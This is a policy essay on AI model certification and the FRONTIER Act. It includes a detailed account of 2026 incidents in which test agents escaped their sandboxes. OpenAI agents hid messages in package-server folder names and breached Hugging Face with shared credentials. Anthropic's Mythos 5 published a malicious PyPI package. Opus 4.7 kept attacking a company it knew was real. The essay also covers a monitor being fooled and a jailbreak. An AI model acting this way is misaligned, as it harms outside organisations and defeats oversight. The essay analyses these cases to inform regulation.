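For an IVO with 100 clients, a 1% chance of exposure would be enough reason to look hard. But probably only a few companies would qualify as very large developers, and several IVOs would share them. An IVO with three clients would have enough reason only if the chance of exposure were above 33%.

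Disasters alone won't give certifiers a reason to look hard. If 10% of models are dangerous and investigators trace 5% of false passes, a firm that certified everything without looking would be caught about once in every 200 models. At ten models a year, that is once every 20 years on average.

There is some evidence that reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupted market, and they expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate. But they add, citing recent American history, that even a very concentrated market doesn't ensure reliable reporting without oversight.

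A certifier's strictness also depends on what it competes for. S&P competed with Moody's and Fitch for the banks' business, which pushed it to rate more generously. If hospitals and insurers refused to buy a model unless a respected firm had certified it, the developer would have a reason to pick a strict certifier. But these buyers would need to know which firms are strict, which is difficult when most reports are partly secret and most false passes never come to light. So reputation can support government checks but is unlikely to replace them.

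### What each remedy would change

If developers paid into a common pool, a regulator could set fees high enough to cover a thorough examination, and careless certifiers could no longer undercut careful ones. But the pool would change little else if developers still chose their certifiers, because a certifier that refused to approve a release would lose the next year's fees to another firm.

Random assignment removes that threat. The company with the flaw-finding model would be assigned a qualified firm by lottery this year and next, regardless of what the last firm concluded. This has practical drawbacks in AI. A lottery among three firms adds little randomness, some firms know biology while others know computer security, and a new examiner needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about the client takes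 a lot of work. The developer could still offer an examiner a job or some other favour.

Re-testing raises the chance of exposure. The table uses the earlier example, in which a refusal costs the certifier $20 million if the developer chooses the certifier, and exposure costs it $50 million. It assumes that random assignment reduces the cost of a refusal to zero, and that an independent second team finds an overlooked danger 80% of the time. If the team re-tests one in five passed models, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.05), or about 20%.

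| Arrangement | Chance of exposure | Penalty above which refusing pays | Most a thorough examination is worth to the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no re-tests | 5% | $400 million | Nothing |
| Developer chooses, one pass in five re-tested | 20% | $99 million | Nothing |
| Developer chooses, half of passes re-tested | 43% | $47 million | $120,000 |
| Random assignment, no re-tests | 5% | Any | $200,000 |
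| Random assignment, one pass in five re-tested | 20% | Any | $810,000 |

Only the last arrangement makes a $580,000 examination worth its cost. Random assignment makes a certifier willing to report a danger, but re-testing makes it worth paying to find one. This fits Duflo and colleagues' view that the parts of their reform worked together.

The true chance of exposure will be lower than calculated if both teams use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same dangers. The re-testers therefore need different methods, and someone has to pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require any such checks, nor does it require that they be chosen at random or done by a different IVO.

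Liability would raise the penalty and give victims some compensation, but the FRONTIER Act mostly rules it out. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its records could not sue the IVO if nobody was killed or seriously injured. The bill bars an IVO from knowingly misreporting, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers, so the IVO's main punishment would be losing its licence.

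There is a reasonable case for some protection. One catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, and without immunity few firms might enter the business or find insurance. Those that did might refuse to certify any model they had doubts about. Full liability also wouldn't deter a firm from risking losses greater than its assets, and the PIP cases show how late liability can arrive. Limited protection would keep more of the benefit of liability. An IVO could be liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, say $100 million, and be required to carry insurance for it. The insurer would then have a reason to check whether the IVO was doing its job.

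Public reports let outsiders compare certifiers. If one firm has examined 20 models and never found a serious problem, while its rivals find one in every third model, customers and officials can ask why. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must publish a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days and explain what it removed. Officials can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seem too broad. But the details that best reveal a careless examination, such as which attacks the examiners tried, would often help an attacker. A list of each IVO's verdicts, along with any dangers that re-testers later found, would reveal much less to attackers. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

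### Government certifiers

Developers can't leave a government agency for a more lenient one, but its officials have other reasons to get the answer wrong. If an official passes the flaw-finding model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, everyone will know who signed the certificate, whereas if the official refuses a safe model, the hospitals it would have protected will never find out. An official who fears blame will therefore tend to refuse too many models or ask for another test. Fear of blame does give the official a reason to look hard, which a private certifier may lack, but it also encourages officials to choose tests that look thorough over tests that are informative.

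Pressure to approve can be just as strong. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead of China, or a senator with a data centre in the state, may press an agency to hurry, and a fixed deadline can have a similar effect, as it has at the FDA. Political pressure can also block a model for the wrong reasons. According to Sexton, the government effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12 through an export control directive, after another company told officials about a way past the model's safeguards. No systematic evaluation preceded the order, and the administration later lifted it without explaining what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability, received no such order. He asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War.

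Sexton's example doesn't prove a political motive, but clear published standards would have made it easier for the certifier to rule one out. Fixed terms for the agency's head, written reasons for each decision and a public record of contacts with the White House would make interference more visible, though they wouldn't stop a determined president.

The prospect of a job in industry can also discourage officials from looking hard. An examiner on a government salary may hope to earn several times as much at one of the companies she examines, and she may not want to be the person who delayed its biggest release. But finding a flaw that the company's own engineers missed is also a good way to impress a future employer. Making examiners wait a year or two before joining a company they have examined would weaken the temptation to go easy on it. It would also make the job less attractive to the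 engineers the agency most needs, unless the government paid them during the wait.

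## What the developer may still do without a certificate

Even an independent, well-paid certifier examines a model only when the developer applies to release it. Until then, the developer can use the model however it likes, and a model it never intends to sell needs no certificate. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organizations' computer systems while the companies were testing them, rather than through products customers were using.

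A gate on release leaves the developer free to do five things, and each can hurt people who have never used the model:

- Train new models and experiment on them. Much of modern training has the model act on practice tasks with real software tools, so it can do damage before it is finished. A thief who copies the flaw-finding model's weights at this stage doesn't need a certificate to use them.
- Test models for dangerous skills, usually with the safeguards off. If the practice network has a way out to the internet, the model may attack a real hospital.
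- Automate the company's own work. A model that writes code and runs servers may hold passwords and handle customers' data, and any weakness it leaves in the code reaches everyone who installs the product. A risk report by Anthropic on Mythos Preview notes that the model works more autonomously than any earlier one, and that its skill makes it better at getting round restrictions.
- Use one model to build the next. If the older model marks its successor's work carelessly, the successor may learn that cheating pays. The certifier would later examine the successor but might never see the model that helped to train it.
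- Give the model to selected users, where the rules allow limited release. One of them may misuse it, or a criminal may steal an employee's login.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious case began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June 2026. OpenAI didn't intend to release these models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the most important of them Internal Model 1. Agents (running copies of a model that use software tools) worked on separate tasks in isolated sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the server as a message board, and from May 26 they also made it fetch material from the internet.

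One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, heavy agent traffic crashed the server. The managers who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board. Their staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new message board, where they wrote their messages as folder names.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began looking for answers elsewhere, and on July 10 one of them shared 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

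Over the next few days, the agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Most of the agents gained nothing from the attack, because they had already worked out the hidden strings from public code. Their messages show that they expected the grader to check their method too, but it did not. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part.

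OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. By then, Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21.

A release gate would never have covered Internal Model 1, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset, is a harder case. Fortune (2026) described Sol at the time of the disclosure as OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model, so under a gate it would have held a certificate. But that certificate would have covered the version released to customers, and for the test OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals and left out the safeguards in that version. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal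 instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. A certifier could therefore have been right to pass Sol without preventing the breach.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by the testing firm Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

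In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task.

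In July, Anthropic considered these closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told the models that nothing they encountered was real. It changed its mind after a longer assessment in September. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI attack, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model gave up on the original plan only when it was told outright in a message that the system was live and not a replica.

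This finding matters for certification as well as internal use. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe, so a certifier that repeated those audits would probably have missed it too.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta did not name the model, but *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a report in The Information that it was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had released that model on July 9 (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

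Google's case happened in May, but the public learned of it only in September, through The Wall Street Journal. Again, a fictional target in one of Irregular's exercises shared its name with a real company. A Gemini model guessed a password to enter that company's service, and in two other runs it entered other companies' systems with login details it had found in public repositories. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that each time, the model stopped once it recognized that the systems were real. Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm.

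| Model | Date of the intrusion | Released by then? | Would a release gate have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | July | No, and never meant for release | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public by July 21 | To the product, but not to a test with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | January | No, an unfinished version | Not yet |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | April or later | Probably not, since Anthropic runs these tests before release | Not yet |
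| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | April or later | Probably not, for the same reason | Not yet |
| Anthropic's research model | April or later | No, and no plan to release it | No |
| Meta's model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Disclosed in August | Unclear | Not to the test |
| Google's unnamed Gemini model | May | Unclear; Google says only that it was not the latest | Not to the test |

"Not yet" understates the problem, because a developer that wanted a certificate would have had to run tests like these to get one. The certifier would run more tests of its own, and outside testers can have accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies Mythos 5 as the model in the incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August. A certification requirement therefore increases dangerous testing, and a law that creates one should also set rules for how testers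 contain the models.

There were probably more cases than the known ones. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and the January case came to light seven months later. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback by how long the developers took to detect the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

### Reasons to leave internal use to the developer

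A developer can't study a model without running it. If a law forbade all use until an outside body approved the model, nobody could gather the evidence for approval. Some dangers also appear only in ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use, because long tasks on connected systems are hard to test quickly. That is a good reason to let staff use a model under close supervision, and to be wary of short reviews.

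Internal use also has no clear starting point. A model already takes actions during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Internal Model 1's agents were breaking their restrictions in training weeks before the test that led to Hugging Face. A certification check between training and internal use would have come too late to catch this, while a check before training would require the certifier to judge a model that does not exist yet.

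Outside approval would also be slow. The earlier estimate of 50 full-time specialists covered only released models. If each developer also built ten internal models for every one it released, examining those as thoroughly would take 500 more people, about five times the staff of the British institute. A certifier would have to examine most internal models lightly or not at all, and researchers would spend much of the year waiting.

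Finally, early use helps the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI is continuously using its own models to attack its sandboxes, to repair weak points before other agents find them. The company with the flaw-finding model could do the same with its products. If it had to wait two months for permission, its customers would keep running software with flaws that the model could have found on its first day.

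These are strong arguments against requiring a full certificate for every internal use, but much weaker ones against having any outside rules at all. For instance, a rule requiring the developer to monitor its agents would not stop it from studying a model.

### The incentive to keep the strongest models inside

On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their companies can safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to continue training new ones. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the stricter safety rules the company has already introduced might delay future launches. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers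 at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

In its reply, Anthropic concedes the main weakness of a certification requirement that applies at release. OpenAI's reply, at least as reported, is about releases, which the requirement would already cover. But OpenAI has also tightened its internal rules. According to Inc. Russia, the company published an account on November 18 of temporary halts in training, a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, and a system called Control Room that tracks what models are doing on the company's computers and can stop them.

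Axios' sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims by examining the unreleased models. But recent work in mathematics suggests that these models are well ahead of the public ones. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and an unreleased OpenAI model contributed to proofs for hundreds of problems.

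A strict certification requirement for release would give developers more reason to keep dangerous models for internal use. Suppose the flaw-finding model would earn $400 million in sales and save the company another $300 million when used internally. If the safeguards needed for a certificate cost $100 million, the company will apply for one. If the model is so dangerous that adequate safeguards would cost $500 million, the company will keep it internal and still save the $300 million. The models kept internal will therefore tend to be the hardest to make safe, and a requirement that covers only release won't make the company add safeguards to them. The public is still better off than if the company had sold the model without safeguards, because criminals can't buy access, but the risks of theft, escape and sabotage remain.

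The need for revenue limits this effect. Training is expensive, and a company that sold nothing would soon run out of money, but it can sell what a model produces without selling the model. It could use the flaw-finding model to inspect a bank's software and charge for the report. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so giving a bank only a report probably does not count as deployment. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions the related idea of offering advanced models through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full capabilities. A law with a release gate needs to state whether such an application counts as a release, since a thin application over a powerful model may give users most of the model's abilities.

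### Rules that would apply inside the company

The FRONTIER Act gives the government several ways to learn about internal use and one way to stop it. Besides the assessments and regular summaries already described, the U.S. House of Representatives text requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders that suspend development and internal use as well as release. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers any model made by modifying the original's weights, so a developer could not avoid the order by training the model a little further and renaming it.

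Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The term includes "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the bill does not define. If an agent's forbidden internet access counts, and if one team's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI would have had to send the government a report around the end of May, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Google would have had to report its intrusions confidentially even though it saw no reason to publish them.

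An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because it requires an imminent risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Agents leaving notes on a package server would not have looked like such a risk in May, and even the breach may not have met the test. Under the bill, officials would therefore have had a warning but no clear power to act on it.

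The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. That could catch a dangerous model before it started writing the company's code. But all the 2026 intrusions happened during tests, which come before deployment as the word is ordinarily used, and OpenAI might never have submitted Internal Model 1 for evaluation. To cover such cases, the final bill would have to treat experiments with a capable model as deployment or regulate them separately.

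*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He has the same worry about tests, because the major developers already run them and a bad result may have no consequences.

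The speed limits may include the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help to build its successors. Simple arithmetic shows what this would do. Let T be the number of days a company needs to develop a new model once it can use the previous one, and W the compulsory wait. The number of generations it can complete in a year is

365 / (T + W)

| Development time (T) | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
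|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 days | 18.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The wait matters most when AI has made development very fast. However fast development becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, which gives people some time to study each model before developers use it to build the next. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because a company could keep working on the successor with older models while it waited. The wait would also be difficult to enforce. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software may be using it to build a successor, and an inspector would have to read internal records to find out.

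A waiting period would not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI was testing the model at the time, and developers are supposed to test during the wait.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to using them earlier in the autumn and has begun working with some, according to Amodei. OpenAI made a similar commitment. Thezvi reports that neither company is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents gives an idea of reasonable terms. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

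An evaluator with good access might have helped at OpenAI. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May and the managers who responded to the crash in July each knew part of what was happening, and someone whose only job was to look for dangers might have talked to both. But an evaluator could also have missed a few odd files among millions, as nearly everyone at the company did. Evaluators who spend months beside the staff may come to share their assumptions, and under a voluntary scheme they can only warn. A law could let them report to the government without the company's permission, which would also make them less dependent on its goodwill.

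The remedy that best fits the 2026 evidence is less ambitious than any of these: developers should check every connection before a test. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Such checks would therefore probably have prevented them, as well as Meta's and Google's, and would have cost very little. After Meta's disclosure, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for evaluations of frontier models.

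OpenAI's case needed more than that, since its agents found unknown flaws in a server they were allowed to use. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws the same distinction between an open connection and one the model broke through. Monitoring would have helped most here. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the most severe kind of alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In October METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents still had gaps when outside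 researchers examined it in the summer.

Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested several on records of its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also classified the situation as one. A containment standard should therefore require both isolation and live monitoring, so that an agent that defeats one must still get past the other.

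### Models that fall outside the definitions

The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it would not have covered Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage. The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others and that brought in large revenue the year before. OpenAI had not offered Internal Model 1 to anyone and earned nothing from it. If the bill counts revenue separately for each model, even a model that sells well would be exempt during its first year on sale. A revenue threshold sensibly spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue has little to do with whether a company needs to be able to shut a model down. A threshold based on the developer's total spending or the model's abilities would also cover unreleased models.

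The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act seems to mean a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, which hardly describes a simulated exercise that accidentally reached the internet. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

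Their argument is strongest for the research models that neither company planned to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the European market, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, and the developer of such a model must keep managing its risks after release. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission could do little about the experiment that caused harm, although it could order a company to withdraw even a harmless product.

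### Limited release and the vetting of users

A developer that may choose its first outside users also decides who is trustworthy. Pan reports in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* that Anthropic initially shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected companies and with government agencies in the United States and Britain. OpenAI restricts its specialized cybersecurity model to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

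When a bank applies for access, the developer can fairly reliably confirm that the bank exists, that the person applying works there, and that the bank owns the systems it wants to test. Intentions are much harder to check. Someone who asks the flaw-finding model to look for weaknesses in a widely used open-source program may want to repair them or to exploit them, and the request looks the same either way. Vetting also tends to stop at the organization. If 50 partners each give 200 employees access, the developer has let in 10,000 people, most of whom it has never heard of, and any of their passwords could leak.

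Strict vetting may also lead the developer to exclude people who need the model. Hugging Face had to use open-source models to reconstruct the July attack, and OpenAI admitted the company to the trusted access programme only after the breach. The programmer Simon Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

An outside body could usefully approve the developer's procedure for granting access rather than each user, because individual approvals would take a long time and it could judge users' intentions no better than the developer can. The procedure might require partners to name every person with access, use the model only on systems they own or have permission to test, and keep records that an inspector can read. The outside body could also submit a few false applications to see whether the developer rejects them.

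## Keeping a certificate valid after release

A certifier examines one version of a model, with the tools and filters it has at the time. Suppose the flaw-finding model passes in March and goes on sale in April. By July the developer may have retrained it, given it a web browser and relaxed a filter that annoyed customers. Attackers will have had three months to look for a way past the other filters.

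A certificate can also go out of date even when the developer changes nothing. A user with more computing power can run the same model for longer or make more attempts, and a given result keeps getting cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If a certifier passes a model because an attack would cost too much for ordinary criminals, that may no longer be true within a year.

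A certificate's conditions can also become too strict. Once several public models have a capability, a filter that blocks it in one of them mostly inconveniences honest customers. A later review should therefore be able to loosen the conditions as well as tighten them.

### Which changes need a new review

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a feature. The change must also be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This requirement is circular, because a developer would have to assess the change to find out whether it needs assessing. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

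Under the bill, a substantial modification requires only a new public report. If a law required certification before release, the same definition of "substantial modification" would determine when a developer had to apply again, so gaps in the definition would matter much more.

| Change to the flaw-finding model | Substantial modification under the bill? | Sensible rule for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
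| Developer publishes the weights | Yes, if it calls for a risk assessment | New certificate first |
| Customers can retrain the model on their own data | Yes, on the same condition | New review of the safeguards |
| Model gains web access | Yes, on the same condition | Test what it can do with the web |
| Developer retrains it without adding features | Unclear; it may count as a new model | Repeat the capability tests |
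| Developer tightens a filter | Probably not | Allow at once, and notify the certifier |
| Price falls by half | Probably not | Recalculate what an attacker can afford |
| Outsider finds a jailbreak | No, since the developer changed nothing | Report it and re-test |

Small changes can add up. If the developer doubles the time the model may run unattended, from one hour to two, a reviewer might reasonably call the change minor. But eight such doublings would raise the limit from one hour to more than ten days. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with the one it tested, rather than with the previous version.

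Requiring review before every change would also delay repairs. If a developer had to wait 30 days to install a filter against a newly discovered jailbreak, criminals could use the jailbreak in the meantime. Letting developers tighten safeguards without waiting for review carries a small risk, because a new filter can accidentally open a gap, but the certifier can check for that afterwards.

### How long a certificate lasts and what developers must report

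An expiry date makes someone look at the model again even if nobody has reported a problem. Suppose attackers find a serious jailbreak on average once every ten months, at random times. The chance that they find at least one within a term of T months is

1 − e^(−T/10)

The chance that a problem arises during a certificate's term is 26% for a three-month certificate, 45% for six months and 70% for a year. If the problem went undetected until the next scheduled review, the model would stay exposed for roughly half the term. Shorter terms reduce this exposure but need more staff. By the earlier estimate, examining 30 releases a year would occupy 50 specialists. If each model stayed on sale for a year, a full second examination after six months would double that to 100. A lighter renewal combined with prompt reporting would need far fewer specialists.

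The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as stolen weights, loss of control, a model deceiving its own developer, and actual catastrophic harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The definition doesn't mention jailbreaks, so a developer could learn that customers were getting the flaw-finding model to write attacks and have no duty to report it until the harm was catastrophic.

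If an IVO decided that the jailbreak invalidated its earlier favourable finding, it would file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer would then have up to 21 days to send the government its response, along with the IVO's opinion of that response. The process could take four weeks, and the model could stay on sale throughout.

A duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm the certifier, so the certifier needs a way to rank them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scoring system that the company has proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A certificate could require a report within a day for any jailbreak above a set score. However, "existing tools"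 includes other AI models, so careless releases of those models would lower the scores of new jailbreaks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government in effect made Anthropic withdraw it. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

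According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected.

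Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies did the same that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

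The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models under export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models stayed available.

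According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask.

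A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said that other companies' models did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

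Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

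### A standing procedure or a dangerous veto

Sexton treats the episode as evidence for mandatory vetting before release. He points out that the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. A standing procedure would have sent Amazon's report to the people who had already tested Fable 5. They could have tried the same requests on a few older models, perhaps within hours, to learn whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. If it did, they could have required a filter against that technique before considering a shutdown.

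Other people may conclude that governments shouldn't have this power at all. The order came a few months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it followed calls from other companies, some of which may have been competitors. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to cross the White House. A law creating a formal veto could make such orders routine.

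The government's position also has some merit. By Friday morning, a company with considerable security expertise had warned it about the jailbreak, and it had no quick way to find out how far the jailbreak went. Most of the reassuring technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. A short pause in a hosted service does little harm compared with the serious attack it might prevent. That justifies a pause of a day or two for testing, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days.

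Rejecting a new law wouldn't remove the danger that opponents of a veto rightly fear, because the government used powers it already had and could use them again. A statute would improve matters if it replaced those powers with a narrower one that had published grounds and a time limit, but opponents would have the better case if it merely added a second veto.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

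The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would partly serve as such a replacement. The Secretary would need to determine that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A few minor flaws that other models can also find would hardly be evidence of one. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

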